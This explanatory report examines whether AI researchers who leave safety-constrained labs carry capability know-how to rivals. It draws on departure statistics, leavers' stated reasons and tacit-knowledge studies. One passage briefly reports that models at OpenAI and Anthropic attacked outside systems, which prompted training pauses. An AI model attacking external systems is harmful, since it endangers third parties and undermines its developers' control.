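# How researchers who change employers carry AI capabilities out of safety-constrained developers

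## What does leakage through people mean?

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, do not all work under the same safety rules. An owner, a law or a company's own policy slows some kinds of work at some labs but not at others. Researchers move between labs, and a few leave to found new ones, taking what they know with them. Leakage through people happens when a safety rule causes such a move, so that work the rule held back at one lab goes ahead at another.

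The rules are uneven, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed. On 30 November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which in turn help build the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

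Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He argues for slowing down enough to steer. He says no safety incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model, and Anthropic will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the safety work by January. He calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports a finding that supports him. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now forgoes about as much progress on such tasks as a twelve-week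 delay did in late 2025.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the old or new start date, though. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic of the company points out that its share prospectus of 26 October already told investors about a "recently" chosen delay of more than a month. The critic believes some delay did occur, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Staff presumably knew of the delay by October, so any count of the departures it caused would have to start weeks before the announcement.

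Other labs kept releasing models in the meantime. Google had just released Gemini 4 Neon, which The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts as the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks. Neon is a mid-tier model, yet Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that it ranks third overall on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score of model ability. OpenAI also released new versions of its Astra and Sol models. Before that, OpenAI had slowed down too. In September the company put the training and testing of its strongest models on hold to work on safety and security, and accepted what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI added that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals hold to comparable standards.

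### What a delay to pretraining holds back

Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of each passage in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make its next predictions slightly better. Amodei said in a 2024 interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, that pretraining alone can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. Further training follows, some of it on scores that people give to the model's answers.

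Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, which depends on how many chips the lab has, how fast they are and how long they run. Architecture is the design of the network, meaning its parts, how they connect and how information passes through them. Researchers who resign can't take the lab's chips, but they can remember its architecture, and a better architecture can produce a better model from the same compute.

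Capability work also includes more than pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing frontier AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the path to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. A rule that covers only large pretraining runs doesn't restrict those methods. Pretraining has remained important since that warning in early 2025. OpenAI now proposes to base capability thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, the ability that pretraining improves.

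### Constrained and unconstrained developers

A developer is constrained if a safety condition slows or limits its capability work, and unconstrained with respect to any condition that does not apply to it. An unconstrained developer is not necessarily reckless. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, so Google is unconstrained with respect to it, but Google reports real-time safeguards in Neon against misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

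The condition can come from three places. The most common at present is the lab's own policy, as with Anthropic's delay. A company can loosen a policy it imposed on itself. In its first scaling policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to fully define the next safety level before it released any model at the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* showed that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with part of that definition missing. Anthropic told the publication that a 2024 revision had superseded the promise.

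Law is the second source. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already applies to Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for it alongside its own scaling policy. thezvi's newsletter post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* treats the framework as the submission for the law and the scaling policy as the one "for real", so a lab's legal duties can be lighter than those it sets itself. The federal law that Amodei wants would be stricter. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that his proposal would let regulators block a commercial release, internal deployment or a training run if they judged the risk unacceptable.

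An owner, or anyone else who controls the company, can also set conditions. Anthropic's early structure came close to separating control from financial interest. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described in 2023 how the founders were handing control of the board to outside experts whose financial gain from the company's success would be limited. Those in control can also put commercial pressure on a company. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes the pressure on it to manage Wall Street's expectations.

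The source of a constraint matters for leakage because it determines how far a researcher must go to escape it. A company's policy applies only within that company, an owner's conditions apply only to the companies the owner controls, and a law applies only within its jurisdiction. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AIs above a chosen capability level appear "within a given jurisdiction", which can be the United States alone or many countries together. International agreement looked distant in the autumn of 2026. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's first call to slow down in September, but Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump said no and that the Chinese response was hostile.

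Whether a move counts as an escape from constraint depends on what the researcher works on, because a lab is seldom constrained in everything it does. Anthropic has put off its large pretraining run but has not stopped smaller-scale internal research, as Amodei acknowledges in a note highlighted by UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). During the 14-day wait, its staff may use the new model for alignment and security work, though not to make its successors more capable. It also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, during the delay. So a researcher who works on large pretraining runs there is constrained, while a colleague on a smaller project may hardly be affected. Similarly, Google has chosen to give only the cyber version of Neon exclusively to "trusted defenders".

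### Leakage and background diffusion

Leakage is capability work that goes ahead at unconstrained developers because of a constraint on other developers. In carbon leakage, similarly, a carbon price in one country drives a factory, and its emissions, to a country without one. Leakage through people happens when the constraint causes a researcher to join a rival or start a company.

Anthropic's delay is an example of how this could happen. Mathur reports that, to use the extra weeks, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Many may welcome the change, but someone who has spent years on pretraining could see a rival start a large run that same month and prefer to be there. Leakage occurs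 if that person resigns for that reason and does the same work at the rival.

Background diffusion is the spread of know-how through job changes that would have happened even without safety constraints. Anthropic's founding is an example. All seven co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and they told Vox that they left because they wanted to build a safety-first company. By that account, they were not leaving to escape OpenAI's safety rules and, if anything, wanted more of them. They still took enough know-how with them to create another frontier lab.

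Separating leakage from background diffusion requires estimating what researchers would have done without the constraint, which is the hard part of measuring leakage. Suppose that 10 of a lab's 100 pretraining researchers would leave for rivals in an ordinary year, and that 14 do so in a year with a constraint (the numbers are invented). Four departures are then leakage and ten are background diffusion, but nobody could tell which four from a list of names, since one person can leave both for better pay and because a project has stalled. Leakage can also occur without any rise in departures, if the constraint leads some people to join a rival instead of a university.

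A constraint may also attract people. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once candidates told them this. He is describing his own company's appeal, and thezvi reasonably objects that candidates who need to show they fit the culture have a reason to name such a practice whether or not it swayed them. Still, a constraint could have a net positive effect on a lab's staff, so an owner should not assume that the effect is negative.

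An owner who controls only some developers needs to know about both leakage and background diffusion, because they matter for different decisions. Leakage is the movement that the owner's own rule causes, so it is a drawback of the rule, and changing the rule can reduce it. Background diffusion continues whatever the owner decides, and it helps determine how long a lead lasts. When labs are only a few months apart, ordinary job changes could help a rival catch up with a paused lab even if nobody resigns because of the pause. An owner who confuses the two may loosen a safety rule needlessly or overlook a real drawback of it.

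### How capability spreads without job changes

Know-how and finished models also get from one developer to another by routes that involve no change of employer:

- Publication: researchers describe a method in a paper and any competent lab can try it, which is also how Amodei hopes that safety techniques will reach Anthropic's rivals.
- Open weights: a developer puts the finished model online for anyone to use, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its v3.2 model in late 2025, and, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* stresses, cannot take it back.
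- Copying from outputs: a developer sends large numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers, a practice that engineers call distillation.
- Theft: intruders copy the weights or the algorithmic secrets behind them, and Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make this harder.

All four move something that already exists, such as a paper or a file of weights. None of them could have taken Anthropic's next model out of the company in December 2026, because Anthropic had not yet trained it. But the people who planned the training run could have taken much of what it needs, including tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by doing and that documents do not fully convey. Restricting access to clusters does little to stop people from leaving with what they remember. A researcher who resigns to join a rival also leaves the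 constrained lab with one fewer researcher, whereas theft leaves the original in place.

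## Who leaves frontier labs, why, and for where?

Researchers were leaving frontier labs for rivals long before any lab paused training for safety, as Anthropic's founding in 2021 shows. Two later waves of departures are notable for who left.

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited from its rivals to staff a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself to people at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, according to OODA Loop's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI appears to have lost the most people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several recruits soon left Meta, some of them for OpenAI.

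In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, for OpenAI. Within days, John Jumper, also at DeepMind, announced that he planned to join Anthropic after a short break, according to Gulf News' *AlphaFold co-creator joins Anthropic as competition for top AI researchers intensifies*. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him to Anthropic soon afterwards.

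Some researchers have returned to a lab they had left. Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, in January 2026 over what Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* calls "alleged misconduct". He rejoined OpenAI, but by June he was leaving it for a second time.

Nobody has published a census of these moves. Keenable, whose software compiles answers from web pages, produced two tallies for January 2025 to early September 2026, and they differ widely. *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025* (2026) covers 13 labs, including new and adjacent ones. *21 documented moves between frontier AI labs since 2025* (2026) covers eight labs and relies on a single press source for 14 of its 21 moves. Keenable doesn't verify either list, so they are leads to check rather than counts. In both, the largest flow ran from OpenAI to Meta and peaked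 in June 2025.

### Counts of arrivals and departures

In August 2026 Zeki Data, a British data company, gave Nolan the most detailed count so far. It uses public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so it may miss some of the best-known leavers, and it may undercount the rest because not everyone has a public profile. Its count still covers far more than the famous names. At ordinary rates of staff turnover, 20,900 people would make well over a thousand job changes a year, so the 57 moves on Keenable's longer list can only be the ones the press found worth reporting.

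Google DeepMind still hires more researchers than it loses, according to Zeki's figures, but its arrivals per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, possibly to start-ups, universities or ordinary technology companies.

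Zeki also found what it calls a net loss in large language models and multimodal systems, the fields closest to frontier training, because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them, against 15.6% of joiners. These specialists' share of DeepMind's staff is falling, but their number is probably still growing, because two people join for each one who leaves. At those rates, every 100 departures would take away about 19 specialists, while the corresponding 200 arrivals would bring in about 31.

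The other main source is SignalFire, a venture capital firm that works from LinkedIn profiles. SignalFire (2025) measured how many employees were still at each lab two years after joining. These employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. OODA Loop also reports a SignalFire ratio of engineers hired to engineers lost.

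| Lab | Arrivals per departure (Zeki, 2025) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, 2025) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2.68 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2.18 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 | 2.07 | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 (Google) | 78% |

Meta's retention figure covers the whole company, because its AI staff have no separate company page on LinkedIn. SignalFire also left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new. SignalFire (2026) did not update the labs' retention figures, so those figures reflect decisions to stay or leave made before the hiring race of 2025.

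SignalFire and Zeki both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third by ratio of arrivals to departures, but their ratios for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. The ratio depends mostly on how fast a lab is growing, so it can't show on its own how many people leave. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough estimate. If D people leave in a year and r times as many join, the staff grows by (r − 1) × D. Zeki puts yearly growth in research and engineering staff at about 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. For every 100 staff at the start of a year, then, Anthropic would lose about 7 (152 ÷ 21) and OpenAI about 21 (97 ÷ 4.7). With SignalFire's ratio of 2.68, Anthropic would lose 90 of every 100, which is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own retention figure, so the two firms are probably counting different groups.

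The estimate is rough because the growth rates appear to be averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. But SignalFire's retention figures give similar numbers. At a steady rate, losing 20% of a group over two years means losing about 11% a year, and losing 33% means about 18%. Engineers at twelve large technology companies had attrition of about 9%, according to SignalFire's 2026 report. So perhaps one in ten of Anthropic's staff and one in five of OpenAI's leave in a year, without any safety constraint to explain it. The effect of a constraint would have to appear as departures above these rates.

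SignalFire's most repeated finding is that engineers' moves between OpenAI and Anthropic ran 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, and those between DeepMind and Anthropic nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire doesn't specify whether these ratios adjust for the size of each lab. If they don't, part of the imbalance arises because a large lab has more people to lose, and SignalFire concedes that some of it was to be expected. The number of people moving between these labs may also be small. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, lists Anthropic's top six sources of hires as Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks, and Anthropic isn't among OpenAI's main sources either. Frontier labs hire much of their staff from companies that don't train frontier models.

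None of these counts includes why people left. The only evidence is the leavers' own statements, what colleagues told reporters, and what the leavers did next. The reasons fall into four groups: safety rules the leavers found too strict, safety work they found too weak, money, and a wish for better research conditions.

### Rules that felt too tight

Shazeer's first exit from Google is the clearest case of a researcher leaving over a limit of this kind. He co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and its rivals. By 2021 he and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, had worked on a chatbot that they wanted Google to release. Google refused, reportedly because executives judged that it fell short of the company's safety and fairness standards. Shazeer and De Freitas resigned that year and founded Character.AI, which let anyone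 chat with invented characters. Shazeer later said that large companies consider launching anything fun too risky for their brand.

The service became popular, including with teenagers. In August 2024 Google agreed to license Character.AI's technology, and Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google with part of their team. Press reports put the price at $2.7 billion, while Axios reported more than $2 billion. Such deals are called acqui-hires because the buyer mainly wants the staff.

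Two months later the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her son had killed himself after months of talking to one of the service's characters, and she alleged that the product had drawn him into a harmful attachment and lacked basic protections for children. Other families brought similar cases. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle several suits, so no court decided whether the product had caused the harm.

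This is the closest case to textbook leakage in the public record. A developer held something back partly on safety grounds, and the people who had built it left and released something similar from a company without that rule. The harm the families alleged is also the kind that release reviews are meant to catch. Still, Google's rule blocked a public release while Google kept training language models, so the departures got around a limit on release more than a limit on capability. Resigning because a lab had delayed a training run would be a different case, and no one of Shazeer's standing has publicly done that.

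His second exit, in June 2026, looks different. By then Google had offered its own chatbots to the public for years, so his old grievance no longer applied. According to Axios, researchers of his rank weigh money, computing power, a company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use that power responsibly. Nothing public connects his move to a safety rule at Google. If he wanted to avoid interruptions for safety, the move did not achieve that, because within three months his new lab paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work.

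The few other cases are weaker, and one concerns publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive ones, to keep competitors from benefiting from them. Nolan reports that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with this change, and that Zeki's researchers think it may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The only evidence for a link is the timing, and over the same period rivals were making large offers and Google was reorganising the lab around its products. The embargo was also a commercial rule, though a safety rule that restricted publishing could well put off the same people.

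Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, also left after a disagreement about publishing, but he wanted more public discussion of AI's harms. The American Bazaar reports that he complained in an internal message about the company's growing reluctance to publish research critical of AI use. He thought the company restricted him too much and, in a sense, that its safety culture was too weak.

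### Safety work that felt too weak

Far more leavers have publicly complained of too little caution about AI's risks than of too much. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about those risks, and Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI's safety culture. In 2026 at least four people resigned from Anthropic or OpenAI with similar concerns.

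Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left on 9 February. In his farewell letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues and wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there, including building defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He had described this in more detail in internal documents, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. He planned to write, do coaching and community work, and perhaps study for a poetry degree.

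Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) counted more than 100 million views of his post on X within days, against 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in its first two days. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic's understood them and raced anyway, on the theory that no rival would be as responsible.

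According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he expected the pressure to race to lead to cut corners, though he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that by 19 November he was planning to work for a non-profit. He would have preferred safety research but thought there was no longer time for it and that only political action could slow the companies down.

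Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and came to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He quit in about August 2026 and explained why on 26 November in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He writes that he left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. He believes that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, but he thinks the problem begins with that sincerity, because people who think their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to do so. He was troubled by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. He has since spent much of his time talking to people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media.

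David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep a single mistake from becoming a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson thought OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without enough care, and mentions no new employer.

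Two of the four, Coxon and Zarkesh, did capability work or built the systems that support it. A pretraining researcher who moves to a non-profit takes skill out of the frontier labs, so a lab with weak safety practices can lose capability staff without any rival gaining them. Such a move has the opposite effect on leakage from Shazeer's first exit.

Most people who share these worries have stayed where they are. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but he kept his job. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The Irish Times, carrying a New York Times article, reported in September that workers at several labs were urging their executives to pause. Pamela Mishkin,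 a former OpenAI employee, announced a group to help staff hold companies to their safety commitments, and encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. Four people resigned and more than 1,300 signed the letter, so the number who leave over weak safety is a poor guide to the number who think safety is weak.

### Pay, and equity before a stock-market listing

AI labs pay much of a researcher's compensation in equity, which usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, only after a period of service. At Anthropic the first shares vest after six months, according to Coxon, who left two months before that. Researchers therefore have a reason to stay until their shares vest. The chance to get equity in a company that is about to go public is also a reason for outsiders to join.

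Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in 2026, so they could offer recruits the chance to own shares before the price jumped. Google and Meta, which had been public for years, could not match this. Five current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that departures had several causes, including pre-listing stock and rivals' cash-heavy offers. Google and Meta have responded with large grants that vest quickly, sometimes within months (Fortune, 2026). Quick vesting attracts recruits but gives them less reason to stay, which may help explain why some of Meta's prized hires left so soon.

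When several people returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher in contact with the staff told Fortune that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. Fortune added that stock options in a young lab look riskier than those in an established one. Axios found that some researchers think their skills will command a premium for only a few more years, until AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. This belief gives them a reason to take the best offer now.

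People's choices support the view that money matters, but it is hard to separate money from mission. Anthropic kept most of its staff in 2025 even though Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. Their decision to stay could reflect loyalty to the company's mission, the prospect of getting rich, or both. OODA Loop put Anthropic's value at $170 billion in 2025, and its listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, almost nine times as much. Amodei seems to see the problem, since a source told Axios that he has worried about new recruits who come for the money.

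Coxon is the best evidence that money does not decide every departure, since he gave up Anthropic shares by leaving when he did. But he kept his OpenAI equity. At Stanford in November he called it "blood money" and said he liked money. After ridicule online, he committed to giving the equity's full value to AI safety organisations.

### Compute, mission and freedom of research

Researchers also told Axios they care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. DeepMind's recent history best illustrates this motive. The lab became known for open-ended science, but Google has since organised it more tightly around Gemini. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and suddenly had to build products.

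The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had, during the previous year, reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the main AlphaFold paper to Gemini and to other scientific projects. Thirteen of the paper's 29 authors have now left the lab, by Zeki's count. Jumper left in June, although he called DeepMind a "special place" and did not blame the reorganisation. Several other senior people, including David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left to run companies where they choose the research.

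Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Reuters that existing start-ups can also offer researchers less bureaucracy and a stronger focus on advanced AI, as Gulf News reports. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's retention partly to the autonomy it gives staff, but bases this on what employees say. SignalFire also invests in technology start-ups, so it has an interest in the idea that culture can outweigh salary.

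Lilian Weng's move bears most directly on safety rules. A co-founder of Thinking Machines, she left in July 2026, saying that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's 14-day wait now slows. Thinking Machines had no comparable rule for her to escape, so her move counts as background diffusion, even though it strengthens research that safety rules aim to slow.

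Leakage would also be easiest to miss when researchers give "freedom of research" as their reason for leaving. If a safety rule leads a lab to postpone a run that a researcher wanted to work on, the researcher might truthfully say that they are leaving for more compute or for a project of their own. Neither they nor their new employer would need to mention the rule.

### What stated reasons can show

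Sorting the best-documented leavers by where they went gives a lopsided result.

| Leaver | Next step | Compared with the lab they left |
|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer, 2021 | Founded Character.AI | Less constrained: no Google review before release |
| Noam Shazeer, 2026 | OpenAI | No clear difference in June; OpenAI paused training in September |
| John Jumper, Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel, 2026 | Anthropic | More constrained since Anthropic's training delay |
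| Lilian Weng, 2026 | OpenAI, according to The Information | No known safety rule at the lab she left |
| Mrinank Sharma, 2026 | Writing, perhaps a poetry degree | Left the industry |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Planned non-profit work | Left the industry |
| Shaya Zarkesh, 2026 | Conversations with other labs, safety groups and the media | No move to another lab known |
| David Robinson, 2026 | Published an essay in The Atlantic | No new employer reported |

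Only Shazeer's 2021 exit fits the pattern of someone leaving because of a safety-related rule and doing the held-back work elsewhere. However, public statements would make such exits look rare whether or not they were. People who resign because they think a lab is too reckless usually want to warn others, while people who resign because they find the safety rules a nuisance gain nothing by saying so and may embarrass a new employer. The press is also more likely to report a dire warning than an engineer's change of job, because the warning draws far more readers.

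Even candid leavers often give mixed reasons. Sharma wrote both that his work was done and that the company's values were under pressure. Zarkesh says his doubts about Anthropic were only part of why he left. Coxon told The New York Times that his decision was a mostly gradual emotional process that eventually snapped, which does not fit into one of four categories. What leavers do next is better evidence than what they say, but a move to a rival would look the same whether they left over pay or a pause.

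Published counts of researchers' moves end too early to show whether the training pauses of 2026 affected departures. SignalFire's latest report dates from June, Zeki compiled its data in August, and Keenable's lists stop in the first days of September. The pauses should offer a test because they limited capability work at known dates. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had attacked outside systems. OpenAI paused again later that month, and Anthropic then postponed a pretraining run.

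The known resignations from those months are some evidence against leakage. Coxon resigned after the first pauses and Robinson's exit became public after OpenAI's September pause, and both wanted more caution. Mathur's report on Anthropic's delay describes staff changing teams but mentions nobody resigning over it. The report is weak evidence against leakage, because staff had known of the delay for only a month or two and a senior researcher may take longer than that to change jobs.

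Any effect of Anthropic's delay will also be hard to isolate in next year's figures, because the company announced the delay within two weeks of its stock-market debut. If more people than usual leave in early 2027, some may want to train large models elsewhere and others may have become rich enough to stop working.

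## What does a researcher carry that papers do not contain?

Anyone can read the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, yet Google and OpenAI have both competed to employ Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote it. Some of what such a researcher knows beyond the papers is secret but easy to write down, such as the architecture of an unreleased model. The rest is tacit knowledge, some of which people may never be able to put into words, according to the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

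A researcher who joins a rival lab can reveal a secret in one conversation, but the rival benefits from their skills only as fast as they can use or teach them.

### A laser that nobody built from the journals

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the classic study of tacit knowledge, examined how laboratories learned to build a new laser. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when other laboratories had not got much beyond half that pressure. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and someone who had built one before could put together a simple version in a few days. Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. None of the builders he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several people had tried.

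Journal articles about the laser left out details that nobody realised were important. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of the lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Those who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

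Builders also spent effort on details that turned out not to matter. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one laboratory trying to copy them could not manage. A British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that talking to each other could have saved about six months and £2,000.

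Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more.

Collins identified 12 links through which laboratories learned to build the laser, and only four were long-term moves of staff. The others were visits and phone calls, which rival AI labs are much less likely to allow each other, so hiring probably matters more for them. The study covers only one device, and Collins accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading anything. In fact, two European laboratories were at most six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version.

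### Copying the atomic bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. In the full text, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), interviewees say that a new designer needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design but could not, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". MacKenzie and Spinardi advise some caution about this testimony, because part of it was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban and the designers' own jobs were at stake.

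The history of the Soviet bomb is better evidence. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb in 1945. The Soviet team decided to copy it and still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project had taken. The team's leader later said that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The Soviets also had to build an atomic industry, so tacit knowledge does not explain the whole delay.

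Britain had information about the bomb and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom helped to write a manual from memory. It still took five years to build a bomb, partly because it had fewer resources and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. The scientists also hadn't worked on every part of the project. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was sketchy, and knowing what the finished bomb looked like was not enough for them to make its parts.

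So a few leavers may bring only part of what a large organisation knows, but that part can save a lot of searching. Fuchs's information gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. Even learning that something is possible can help. Many in France had thought a bomb too ambitious for any country except a superpower, until the British test of 1952 weakened that belief. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the first test of every later national programme seems to have succeeded, which counts against a strong version of their claim.

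### What a leaver knows about training a model

AI differs from bombs and lasers in that engineers can copy training code exactly, and two labs that run the same code on the same data will get much the same model. But departing researchers are not allowed to take the code, so they bring what they remember and what they can do. Axios reports that the most coveted researchers offer judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. Nobody appears to have studied frontier labs the way Collins studied laser builders, so any estimate of what a rival gains from hiring them has to rest on how training works.

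Knowing which ideas failed is useful and quick to pass on. Labs test many changes to a model and drop most of them, and papers seldom report the failures. A rival can't identify them from a finished model, even with stolen weights, so it would have to repeat the tests. In an invented example, a lab uses 1% of its yearly compute to test each of 20 ideas, and two of them work. A recruit who remembers which two could save a rival the other 18 tests, which took 18% of the lab's yearly compute. The recruit could also mislead the rival if an idea failed only because of how the first lab tried it.

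A data recipe specifies which texts go into training, what the filters remove and how much of each source to include. A recruit will probably remember the main choices but not every threshold. Rivals can learn some of this elsewhere, because some developers of open-weight models describe their recipes publicly. A lab can also copy some of another model's behaviour by distilling it, without knowing its training data.

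Settings that work at scale are harder to find. The learning rate, for example, controls how far the software adjusts the weights after each batch, and a rate that suits a small model can ruin a large one. Engineers usually train a series of small models and extrapolate from them. A rival can do the same, and can read the architecture of an open-weight model from the published files, though not usually the learning rate its developer used. But the extrapolation can be wrong, and only a full-size run will show whether it is. A researcher who tells a rival that a certain combination of settings worked at full size could therefore save it months.

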